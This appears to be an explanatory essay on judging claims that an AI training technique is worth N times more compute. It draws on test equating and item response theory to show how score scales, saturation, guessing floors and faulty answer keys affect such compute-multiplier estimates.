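# Using test equating to judge claims that an AI technique is worth N times more compute

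## Compute claims, benchmark scores and the idea of equating

AI developers and forecasters often express an improvement in method as an equivalent increase in compute. For example, OpenAI trained its 2024 model o1 to reason step by step before answering, and o1 did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on hard science questions. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* that, without this training, OpenAI would have needed about nine times GPT-4o's pre-training compute to match o1's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions. Nine is the compute multiplier, N, which is how many times more training compute the reference recipe (the method without the technique) would need to match the score reached with the technique.

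Such a number is only as reliable as the test scores behind it. Scores flatten near their limits, and they often come from different tests because researchers replace benchmarks that are no longer useful. People who run school and admissions exams have dealt with similar problems for about a century. Test equating is the branch of psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities, that makes scores from different tests comparable and specifies when this is impossible.

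### Who uses compute multipliers

Developers use compute claims to decide what goes into the next model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model, describes how researchers train a "ladder" of models of increasing size with a proposed change and compare it with the existing ladder. They call the result efficiency gain, and a gain of 1.3 means that the old recipe would need 30% more compute to do as well. Compute can be measured in operations or training time, and the choice can change which recipe looks better. One alternative network design had a gain of 1.03 when the researchers counted operations but 0.82 when they counted training time, so Microsoft kept its own layout.

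Such gains can be small. Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, let a model learn some settings for encoding word order that developers usually fix by hand. At the largest size they trained, the standard version would have needed 3.4% more compute to match it. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports a multiplier of 1.91 for a modified network when training data was plentiful, which saves nearly half the compute. When fresh data was scarce, the multiplier fell below one, so the change wasted compute. Companies advertise multipliers too. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claimed that the company could reach the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute, based on curves that Meta had fitted to a series of small models.

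Forecasters turn multipliers into yearly rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several: an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a fixed performance halves about every eight months, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of around 4x a year, and about 3x a year from a study of prices. Growth rates multiply, so one doubtful factor can change a forecast substantially. For example, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), accepting a "purported" threefold yearly gain from techniques applied after training would raise one growth rate from 25x to 75x a year.

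These claims also matter to people who want to regulate AI by training compute. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Such a cap would be less effective if developers could get a tenfold gain without a larger training run. Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) started from the tenfold figure for reasoning models and asked whether longer reasoning undermines the proposal. The evidence suggested that it mostly does not, because models with more training compute still scored higher at any given reasoning budget. Epoch AI's earlier study, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which introduced the term "compute-equivalent gain" for the multiplier,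 was more cautious. It estimated that prompting, tool use and similar additions typically give gains of 5x to 30x, and advised that safety policies leave a buffer for improvements made after training.

### Training compute, benchmarks and the reference curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A common approximation, which Karypis and colleagues use, is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Training a model with 2.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The ceiling in the MIRI proposal is about 1,300 times that.

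A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, treats every benchmark as a table with a row for each model, a column for each question and a result in each cell. A model's headline score is usually the average of its row.

The reference curve shows how score varies with training compute for models built without the technique. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI found that most models below 10²⁴ FLOP did little or no better than guessing, and that above this level accuracy rose by around 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. To express a technique's benefit in terms of compute, an analyst finds the point on the curve where the score equals the new model's score, and compares the compute at that point with the compute used to train the new model.

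Scores cannot keep rising by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute for long, because the scale stops at 100%. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the upper limit that they no longer separate better models from worse ones. AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students, is saturated. *Microsoft strikes out on its own* lists four models at 93.1%, 95.6%, 97.0% and 99.8%. The year's two AIME papers hold 30 problems between them, so the spread is about two problems. The curve is so flat there that one wrong answer can change the implied compute enormously. Scores at the bottom of a scale can also fail to separate models. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), accuracy on the two-choice benchmark WinoGrande stayed at chance however much compute the models had, and the researchers dropped it.

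Flattening also means that a percentage point represents different amounts of improvement at different scores. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's errors, going from 80% to 90% removes half, and going from 90% to 100% removes all of them, including those on questions with a faulty answer key. Statisticians often handle this by converting a proportion p into its logit, ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The logit is 0 at 50%, 0.41 at 60%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.20 at 90%, and it grows without limit as p approaches 100%. In logits, the gain from 80% to 90% is therefore twice the gain from 50% to 60%.

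The difference in compute can be much larger than that. For example, suppose the logit of the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the score rises by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute near 50%. Going from 50% to 60% then takes about 7 times more compute, going from 80% to 90% takes about 49 times more, and no finite amount is enough to go from 90% to 100%. Real curves need not have this exact shape, but a curve with a ceiling has to flatten somewhere.

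### When the new exam turns out harder

Suppose a licensing exam comes out in a new edition every year, which testers call a test form. Each form follows the same plan but uses different questions. Candidates averaged 70 points on last year's form and 64 on this year's. These averages alone don't show whether the new questions are harder or this year's candidates are weaker.

One remedy is to hand out both forms at random within a single group. The two halves then differ in ability only by chance, so a six-point gap comes from the questions, and in the simplest adjustment a 64 on the new form counts as a 70 on the old one. Often this is impossible, for instance because last year's form is already public. Testers then put some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both forms and keep them secret. If both years' candidates get 60% of the anchor items right, they are about equally able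 and the new form is harder. If this year's candidates get only 54% right, at least part of the drop in scores is because they are less able.

Linking is any procedure that relates scores on one test to scores on another, and equating is the strictest kind. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) explains that equating corrects for unintended differences in difficulty between forms built and administered in the same way, so that their scores can be used interchangeably. It lists six requirements, including that both forms measure the same thing. Testers can also link tests that don't meet these requirements, but the result is weaker. It may be a set of comparable scales that hold only for a particular group of test takers, or a prediction of one score from the other. The formula that best predicts test Y from test X is not the reverse of the one that best predicts X from Y, so a prediction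 works in only one direction.

The history of equating goes back to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for American recruits in the First World War. Its makers wrote several forms to prevent cheating and assigned questions to them at random so that the forms would be about equally hard. They checked the difficulties, kept the forms that passed, and treated the raw scores as interchangeable without adjustment. In the early 1920s statisticians worked out formulas for matching the score distributions of two tests. The SAT, the American college admissions test, had two editions in 1938 and in 1941 used anchor equating, which allowed for differences in ability between the groups taking each edition. In the 1950s and 1960s Frederic Lord and Georg Rasch shifted attention from the total score to the individual question. Their work is part of what psychometricians now call item response theory (IRT).

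IRT models give the chance of a correct answer from the test taker's ability and the question's properties. A widely used one is the two-parameter logistic model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If a question has b = 1 and a = 1.5, a test taker with θ = 1 has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%, at θ = 2 and 18% at θ = 0. If a were 0.5, the chances at θ = 2 and θ = 0 would be 62% and 38%, so the question would be much less useful for telling the two test takers apart. The logit of P is a(θ − b), so the model is a straight line in logits.

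Ability and difficulty are on the same scale in this formula, so an analyst can compare test takers who answered different questions. But adding 1 to every θ and every b leaves every probability unchanged, so a benchmark analyzed on its own has an arbitrary zero (and, by a similar argument, an arbitrary unit). Putting two benchmarks on one scale therefore requires some overlap between them. In school testing, the overlap is usually shared questions. For AI, it can also be models that have taken both benchmarks.

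### When a compute claim needs linking

Many compute claims need no linking. If the reference models and the technique's model took the same test under the same conditions, their scores are already on the same scale. Karypis and colleagues, for example, compare models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on the same validation data. Microsoft AI does the same, and keeps the losses comparable by having all its models split text into tokens identically.

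The o1 estimate also passes as far as the test is concerned, since Epoch AI took both the reference curve and o1's score from GPQA Diamond. Its weak point is the testing conditions, which differ because reasoning models write far more before they answer. When Epoch AI compared versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, about half of the gain seemed to come from the training and half from the extra thinking. If o1 is similar, the factor of nine reflects the training and the extra thinking together, at a certain thinking budget, and the training alone is worth less. Linking cannot correct for this, because the difference is in what o1 was allowed to do during the test. Smaller differences in conditions matter too. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the same model scores differently on the same questions of BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, depending on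 the prompt format.

Linking is needed when the reference curve is based on a retired benchmark and the new model has been tested only on the successor. For example, ARC-AGI, a visual puzzle test from 2019, later got a harder second version. If an analyst used the original version's curve to interpret a score on the second, the new model would look weaker than it is and the compute multiplier would be too low.

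A benchmark's contents can also change while its name stays the same. LiveCodeBench keeps adding programming problems, and in the data that Stanford AIMS Lab describes, older models had taken 713 or 880 problems while newer ones had taken all 1,055. The lab warns that ability estimates from different periods are not directly comparable without equating. Scoring every model only on the problems they all took is a risky shortcut, because those problems are the oldest and so the most likely to have leaked into the newer models' training data.

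Combining several benchmarks also requires linking, because 60% on an easy benchmark is not equivalent to 60% on a hard one. Microsoft AI combines nearly 40 internal benchmarks into a composite. It first normalises them against a fixed reference model, then weights them by its own priorities, with half the weight on code. This is a fairly simple version of the problem, because the composite works like one long test as long as every model is run on every benchmark.

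Public data are patchier, since different models have been tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models and benchmarks on a single capability scale, then estimates how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. One check that compared models directly gave reductions from 2x to 400x, with a median of around 10x a year, but the researchers considered the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* used a different composite, the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and estimated 60x a year. That is at least fifteen times the 3x or 4x a year that other forecasters use. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since MIRI's estimate follows only the models that reached each level with the least compute so far. It is hard to know how much comes from the scale until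 someone checks the scale itself.

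## Calculating a compute multiplier and finding where the score scale matters

Calculating N on a single benchmark takes three steps. The analyst tests reference models of several sizes and fits the reference curve f(C), where C is training compute. The analyst then takes the model that uses the technique, with its training compute C₁ and its score s, and finds the compute C* at which the reference curve reaches the same score, so that f(C*) = s. Dividing gives the multiplier:

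N = C* / C₁

Suppose reference models score 40%, 60% and 78% after 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and a model trained with a new technique scores 78% after 10²⁴ FLOP. The reference models need 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same score, so N is 10.

The curve has to rise along its whole length, because on a flat stretch many values of C* would fit. The reference models also need to be about as good as their compute allows. If their developers wasted half of that compute and the technique's developers wasted none, N would be twice as large as it should be.

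### Why rescaling the scores doesn't change N

On a graph with compute along the bottom and score up the side, N is a horizontal distance. Start at the technique's model and move sideways until you hit the reference curve. Stretching or squeezing the vertical axis moves both ends of that line up or down together. To prove this, let g be any strictly increasing function, such as the logit, and apply it to every score:

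1. The reference curve becomes g(f(C)), and the technique's score becomes g(s).
2. A strictly increasing g never gives two different scores the same value, so g(f(C*)) = g(s) exactly when f(C*) = s, and C* and N stay the same.

A percentage point is often worth more at 90% than at 50%, but a critic who objects to a compute claim on these grounds also has to show that the scale affected the calculation somewhere.

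Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, extended this idea by using compute itself as the score. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and reward, and its average reward may not rise smoothly with compute. They therefore defined a model's "intrinsic performance" as the least compute any model in a reference family needs to reach the same reward. This is C* in the notation above, and N is C* divided by the compute the developer actually used.

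### Where the scale does matter

The proof assumes that the analyst knows f. In practice, the analyst knows f at only a few points and has to draw a line through them, and a line that is straight on one score scale is curved on another.

With the same three reference models, a technique that scores 70% after 10²⁴ FLOP falls between the 60% and 78% models. Linear interpolation in accuracy puts it 10/18 of the way up, so N is 10 to the power 0.556, or about 3.6. In logits, the scores of 60%, 70% and 78% become 0.41, 0.85 and 1.27, which puts the technique 51% of the way up and makes N about 3.3. The table adds two other scales that a reasonable analyst might choose. The normal scale converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, and equal steps on the error scale cut the error rate by equal factors.

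| Scale on which the line is straight | N if the technique scores 70% | N if it scores 78% | N if it scores 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.6 | 10 | 46 |
| Normal scale | 3.3 | 10 | 96 |
| Logit | 3.3 | 10 | 121 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 3.0 | 10 | 208 |

A score of 78% matches that of a reference model, so the choice of scale doesn't affect the multiplier. At 70% it has little effect. At 90% the multipliers differ by more than a factor of four, because no reference model scored that high and the analyst has to extend the line past the last one. At 95% the gap widens, with a multiplier of 88 in accuracy and about 900 in logits, even before allowing for sampling error near the ceiling. The 40% model does little to help choose between scales, because the three reference points lie nearly on a straight line in accuracy, on the normal scale and in logits. They curve noticeably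 only on the error scale.

The direct remedy is to train a larger reference model, which is expensive. A cheaper one is to fit the curve to small models on each scale and check which scale predicts the larger models well. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) converted average rewards into a variant of Elo, the rating system from chess, and found that Elo scores were much more predictable. The fitted laws held for training runs up to a hundred times larger. That result comes from two game-like environments, so it doesn't show that Elo is the best scale for exam-style benchmarks.

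Averaging over benchmarks makes the compute multiplier depend on the score scale, even when there is nothing to extrapolate. Suppose a reference model with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 50% on benchmark X and 90% on benchmark Y, and one with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 60% and 95%. At 10²⁴ FLOP, technique P raises only the X score, to 58%, and technique Q raises only the Y score, to 95%. P has the higher average accuracy (74% against 72.5%), but Q has the higher average logit (1.47 against 1.26). If we interpolate linearly in log compute between the two reference models, P is worth 3.4 times the compute and Q 2.2 times when we average accuracy, but P is worth 1.9 times and Q 4.4 times when we average logits. No amount of extra data on these two benchmarks would settle which technique should rank higher.

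It is safer to calculate N on each benchmark before averaging. P then has multipliers of about 6.3 and 1, with a geometric mean of 2.5, and Q has multipliers of 1 and 10, with a geometric mean of 3.2. These figures are nearly the same on both scales. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each benchmark.

Regressions can hide the same problem. A forecaster with data on many models might fit

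score = α + β log₁₀C + γT

where T is 1 for models that use the technique and 0 for the rest. The estimated multiplier is 10 to the power γ/β. This assumes that the reference curve is a straight line on whatever scale the forecaster used. Suppose a technique does nothing at all, and the only model that uses it has 10²⁶ FLOP and scores 89%, exactly what the old recipe would have scored. A line through the three reference models predicts 97%, so in accuracy the technique appears to have an N of 0.36, as though it wasted nearly two thirds of the compute. In logits N is 0.99, which is about right. Newer techniques tend to appear in larger models, so this is a realistic danger.

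### How Davidson and colleagues estimated the first multipliers

The procedure above comes from Tom Davidson and colleagues' 2023 Epoch AI study of prompting, tool use and other "post-training enhancements". Papers on these enhancements used different benchmarks with different units, so Davidson's team used training compute as a common unit.

They used only published results, searching for cases in which a smaller model with the enhancement outscored a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on N. For example, one paper trained a "verifier" to rate 100 candidate solutions to each maths problem and submit the highest-rated one. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so N is above 26.

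This method uses only the order of the two scores, so it works on any scale. The technique that scored 90% in the example above has a compute multiplier of more than 10, because it beat the reference model that used ten times as much compute. That claim is much easier to defend than a multiplier of 121.

Most of the enhancements came out above 5 and some above 20. A selection shows how much the figure varies with the benchmark:

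| Enhancement | Estimated N | Cost of running the model, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools) | Above 20 on facts, maths and dates; above 7 on question answering; no gain in translation | 1x |
| Chain of thought (prompting the model to reason step by step) | Above 9 on several benchmarks | Up to 10x |
| Verifier for maths solutions | Above 26 | 200x |
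| AlphaCode's methods for choosing which programs to submit | About 6 | Under 2x |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science and technology; above 67 on harder maths | 1x |
| InstructGPT (training on human demonstrations and preferences) | Above 3,900 at following instructions; above 130 on some language benchmarks; no gain on many | 1x |

The 3,900 multiplier for InstructGPT is a good example of a number to distrust, because the benchmark measured whether people preferred the model's answers, which is what its developers had trained it to achieve. Davidson and colleagues call the figure overly optimistic.

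Where the study couldn't get a bound, it sometimes fitted a curve, usually a straight line in accuracy against the logarithm of compute. These estimates were much less stable than the bounds. For Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM with further training on scientific text, the ranking method gives a multiplier above 67 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The straight line gives 1,700. Adding majority voting, in which the model solves each problem many times and submits its most common answer, raises this to 1,200,000. On GSM8K, an easier set of maths problems, the same two calculations give 5 and 6. The study describes some of these estimates as "implausibly high" and attributes this to the straight-line fit.

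Another of their estimates shows why the reference curve has to rise. They checked chain of thought on a second family of models by drawing a line between the scores of a 52-billion-parameter model and a 175-billion-parameter model. On Aqua, a set of algebra questions, the larger model did worse, so the line sloped downwards and N came out at 0.05. Taken literally, this would mean that chain of thought wasted 95% of the compute, and they called the estimate meaningless.

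On the other seven benchmarks in that check, chain of thought had a compute multiplier between 1.2 and 2, far below the 9 or more calculated from the PaLM models. The gap is partly because these benchmarks involved less maths, and partly because Google had trained the largest PaLM model on too little text for its size. That model therefore scored lower than its compute would suggest, which flattened the reference curve and inflated the PaLM estimate of N.

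They listed several other reasons for caution. Two of their 13 estimates compared models from different families, so the technique was not the only difference. Researchers may also choose benchmarks on which their own technique does well. A huge N can mean that extra compute hardly helps on that benchmark, rather than that the technique is very good. N has no meaning for tasks that no model can do without the technique, such as browsing the web. N can also change with the amount of compute, and then the factor by which the old recipe must increase compute to match the new one differs from the factor by which the new one can cut compute and still match the old one.

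An N of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a technique as useful as five times more training, because training compute improves many abilities at once, while a technique such as giving the model a calculator improves only arithmetic. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, later tried to turn the estimates into a trend over time. They got only very rough rates and concluded that they didn't have enough data without new experiments.

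In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran the sort of controlled experiments that Davidson's team had recommended. They changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Every version reached the target, so they didn't have to extend a curve or choose a scale. Most changes were worth less than 2x. The product of the individual gains over an older network design was 21.7x, but the changes together gave only 7.9x. Davidson's team had suspected that gains would overlap in this way but lacked the data to check. Multiplying published values of N is therefore likely to overstate the total gain.

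### Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning training

The ninefold figure for o1 comes from a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) that Epoch AI fitted to one developer's ordinary models, relating their benchmark scores to pre-training compute. For C₁, Epoch AI used the compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model probably came from. A plain sigmoid is a straight line in logits, so fitting one corresponds to the logit row in the table of scales above. The multiplier depends on this choice of curve wherever a reasoning model outscored every ordinary model in its family.

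Epoch AI repeated the calculation with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH level 5 (competition problems for high-school students) and OTIS Mock AIME (a harder practice competition). It also tried other OpenAI reasoning models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of around 10x.

The multipliers varied by benchmark without a consistent pattern. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while Claude gained more on MATH. With its largest thinking budget, Claude's multiplier on Mock AIME was four times its multiplier on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing, which would put N near 1, and about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no gain from reasoning.

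Epoch AI called parts of its method "quite suspicious". It had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. For Claude, Epoch assumed that 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. Most other developers had released too few suitable models, or too little information about compute, for Epoch to fit a curve.

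The curve is also biased, because later models in a family benefit from better methods as well as more compute, and the fit attributes both gains to compute. This makes the curve too steep and N too small. A large N may also describe a training run that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text. The evidence supports a compute multiplier of roughly one order of magnitude on maths and science questions, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish nine from five or twenty.

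### Asking how much better a model is

People often want to know how much better a new model is, or whether progress is speeding up. These are vertical comparisons, which the proof doesn't cover. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that most benchmarks are loose collections of tasks, so their designers' choices stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, had 300 in its main tiers, so a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. The score alone doesn't show whether mathematical ability really accelerated or the model learned one skill that 60 similar problems all required.

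Lizka grants in a footnote that lags and ratios can cancel out the dubious units. N is a ratio of this kind, and so is a statement that one developer reaches another's scores nine months later. (The footnote adds that saturation can still spoil such comparisons.)

Because the units cancel, N doesn't measure how much better one model is than another. A 2026 essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that a model with ten times the effective compute is not therefore ten times as capable. It also illustrates the problem with treating a convenient scale as a measure of capability, using results from the evaluation group METR. METR scores models by the length of the software tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long a human would need. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 719. If minutes measured capability,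 that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is an ordinary-looking step of a little over one doubling.

What these comparisons need is an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. An ordinal scale gives only the order. The ability scale θ of item response theory looks like an interval scale, but its equal steps come from the formula. In the two-parameter model from the previous section, write A for e^θ and B for e^b. The chance of a correct answer becomes

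P = Aᵃ / (Aᵃ + Bᵃ)

which gives exactly the same predictions. Three test takers at θ = 0, 1 and 2 are equally spaced on the old scale. On the new one they are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the second gap is nearly three times the first. No set of answers could show which spacing is right.

The psychometrician Frederic Lord used the freedom to transform the ability scale in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (1974). He found in six data sets that harder questions also tended to have higher discrimination, and he removed this awkward correlation by transforming the scale. His chapter *Estimating True Score Distributions* notes that a test taker's true score (roughly, the average over many repetitions) always rises with ability, but along a different curve for each test. So if scores rose linearly with ability on one benchmark, they would not on most others.

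The choice of scale can reverse an important finding. Earlier research had found that the gap in average reading scores between Black and white American children grew quickly in the first years of school, which suggested that schools might be responsible. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, Bond and Lang (2013) searched for rescalings that kept every child's rank but made this growth as small or as large as possible.

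In the 2012 working-paper version, the gap on the published scale of one widely used test grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade. One rescaling made it shrink from 0.24 to 0.06, and another made it grow from 0.12 to 0.64. In a second, nationally representative survey, the growth could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.62, depending on the scale.

Some of these scales look odd, with long flat stretches and sudden jumps. Bond and Lang answer that a test might measure a few distinct skills, such as recognizing letters and then words, and that incomes are distributed oddly too. They also chose the scale on which preschool vocabulary scores best predicted kindergarten reading scores. That scale differed only modestly from the published one, but the gap shrank slightly, from 0.24 to 0.19.

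Bond and Lang compare test scores to utility, the economist's measure of how much people value things, which also has no natural unit. Economists therefore ask how much money would compensate someone for a loss. A compute multiplier similarly measures how many times more FLOP would make up for not having a technique.

### The case for treating scores as equal-interval anyway

Psychometricians have known about this problem for decades, but most still average test scores. Moses quotes Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 textbook, which openly treats ordinal measurements as interval ones and defends this by arguing that the only meaningful test is "the usefulness of the resulting scale". If averages and regressions on a scale predict things people care about, the lack of a theoretical guarantee may not matter much.

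A more ambitious defence uses the Rasch model, a version of IRT in which every question has the same discrimination. One step up in ability then adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every question, which gives the steps a real meaning. But Moses explains that this model often fits badly, and that removing the questions that don't fit can narrow what the test measures. Even a perfect fit would only give equal steps in the log-odds of answering questions correctly, which need not be equal steps in mathematical ability.

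I find no better reply than Nielsen's.

 

In *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability*, Nielsen (2015) considers three students with SAT scores of 1000, 1500 and 1510. The published scale may not be exactly right, but the student with 1500 is surely closer to the one with 1510 than to the one with 1000. Keeping only the order of the scores would lose that information. Nielsen therefore asks how wrong a scale would have to be to overturn a given conclusion.

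The published scale would usually have to be very wrong to reverse the sign of a gap measured at a single time. For the Black-white reading gap in one large survey, the true scale would have to differ from the published one by at least two standard deviations somewhere. Changes in gaps over time were much easier to reverse. A difference of 0.15 standard deviations could be enough to reverse the trend in the reading gap between richer and poorer students. *Test Score Measurement and the Black-White Test Score Gap* (Penney, 2017) offers another check, which normalizes scores so that the result is the same under any rescaling that preserves their order.

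Nielsen's distinction also applies to AI. If one model is far ahead of another on a benchmark, it will usually remain so under any sensible change of scale. But a claim that progress has accelerated compares two differences at different points on the scale, as a change in an achievement gap does, so a modest rescaling can reverse it. Anyone who claims acceleration should show that it holds in logits as well as in accuracy, or restate the claim in compute.

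## Measuring a multiplier when scores are near the floor or ceiling

Rescaling the scores leaves N unchanged if each score is treated as exact, but a real score comes from a limited number of questions. A model that got 485 out of 500 right might have got 480 or 490 on another equally hard set. How much this variation affects the estimate of N depends on how steep the reference curve is at that score.

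### How score errors become compute errors

Over a short stretch, the reference curve is nearly straight. A small change in log compute therefore changes the score by that amount times the slope. To go the other way, from an error in the score to an error in compute, we divide by the slope:

standard error of log₁₀C = standard error of the score / slope of the reference curve

The standard error is the typical size of a chance error. For a model that gets a proportion p of n questions right, it is √(p(1−p)/n). Suppose the reference curve is

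score = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5(log₁₀C − μ)))

where μ is the log compute at which models score 50%. The slope of this curve is 1.5p(1−p), so the standard error of log₁₀C comes to 1/(1.5√(np(1−p))). With 500 questions, this gives:

| Score | Standard error of the score (points) | Slope (points per tenfold compute) | One standard error, as a factor in compute | 95% margin when comparing two such models |
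|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 37.5 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 24 | 1.19 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 13.5 | 1.26 | 1.9 |
| 97% | 0.8 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 7 |

The score's standard error at 97% is about a third of what it is at 50%, but the slope is nearly nine times smaller, so the compute estimate is less precise. Matching the precision that 500 questions give at 50% would take about 4,300 questions at 97%.

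The last column applies when an analyst reads compute figures off the curve for two models, one with the technique and one without, and divides them to get N. If the errors are independent, the combined standard error is √2 times that of a single model, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times the combined error. An estimated multiplier of 2 is clearly more than noise when the models score around 50%, but could easily be noise when they score around 97%. These margins are somewhat too wide if both models answered the same questions, because some of the chance error cancels. The 99% row is only a rough guide because it is based on five wrong answers.

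Real curves can be much flatter than this one. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.6 points. Scores on that benchmark rise about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, so one standard error corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute, before allowing for any error in the curve.

### When 100% is out of reach

Benchmarks contain questions with wrong answer keys, and graders sometimes reject correct work, so a perfect model would score below 100%. OpenAI found many cases in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, where tests rejected working solutions.

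Suppose that 10 of our 500 questions are faulty, so the real ceiling is 98%, and a model scores 97%. An analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100% counts 485 right answers and 15 mistakes, which gives odds of 97 to 3. But 10 of those mistakes are on the faulty questions. On the sound questions the model has 485 right and 5 wrong, so its odds are 97 to 1. That is three times the analyst's figure, which raises the logit by ln 3, or 1.10. Dividing by 1.5 gives 0.73 in log₁₀C, so the analyst understates the compute needed by a factor of about 5.4.

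This holds μ and the slope fixed. Refitting the curve doesn't help much if the reference models are in the middle of the scale. With reference models at 30% and 70% on the faulty test, the analyst's estimate at 97% would still be too low by a factor of 4.4. The same 2% of faulty questions matters far less at lower scores, where the factor is 1.4 at 90% and 1.07 at 50%. The analyst can also assume too low a ceiling, in which case a score above it corresponds to no amount of compute.

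One cheap check is to read the questions that the best models get wrong. At 97% there are only 15 of them.

### The guessing floor

A model that knows nothing still gets about 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use a version of item response theory that allows for both limits. It adds a guessing rate c and a maximum success rate d to the two-parameter model. Doing the same to our reference curve gives

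score = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−1.5(log₁₀C − μ)))

If c is 25% and d is 100%, a score of 30% is 5 of the 75 possible points above chance, or 6.7%. An analyst who ignores guessing uses 30% instead of 6.7% and overstates the compute level by a factor of about 16, again with μ and the slope fixed. At a score of 90%, the factor is still 1.6.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) corrected scores for chance by subtracting the chance score and dividing by the range above it. They estimated the chance score for each multiple-choice benchmark by training ten tiny models and averaging their results.

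The correction removes the bias, but the noise from lucky guesses remains. With 500 four-option questions and a score of 30%, one standard error corresponds to a factor of about 2 in compute, compared with 1.16 if guessing were impossible. The uncertainty is also lopsided. The 95% range for the score is 26% to 34%, which corresponds to a range in compute from 13 times lower to 2.7 times higher than the estimate. On such a test, compute estimates are most precise at a score of about 68%, compared with 50% if guessing were impossible.

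Psychometricians use the same rule to judge questions. A question's Fisher information, which measures how much it helps estimate ability, is the square of its slope divided by P(1−P), where P is the chance of a correct answer and the slope is how fast P rises with ability. Questions that nearly everyone gets right or has to guess provide very little information.

### Why accuracy follows an S-shaped curve

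Having a floor and a ceiling forces the curve to flatten at both ends, but doesn't explain its shape in between. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, suggest an explanation based on loss:

1. A model's loss, once we subtract the part that no model could remove, is roughly −ln of the probability it gives to the correct next token.
2. This loss falls as a power of compute, AC^(−α), where A and α are constants.
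3. If an answer takes T tokens and every one has to be right, the chance of a correct answer is exp(−TAC^(−α)).

Plotted against log compute, this is a Gompertz curve, an S-shape that rises quickly from the floor and approaches the ceiling slowly. Near the ceiling, the error rate is proportional to the loss. Fogelson and colleagues use a well-known estimate of α to calculate that halving the error rate would take about 90 times more compute, compared with about 3 times more on our example curve. If errors fell at the slower rate, one standard error at 97% would correspond to a factor of 5 in compute rather than 1.5.

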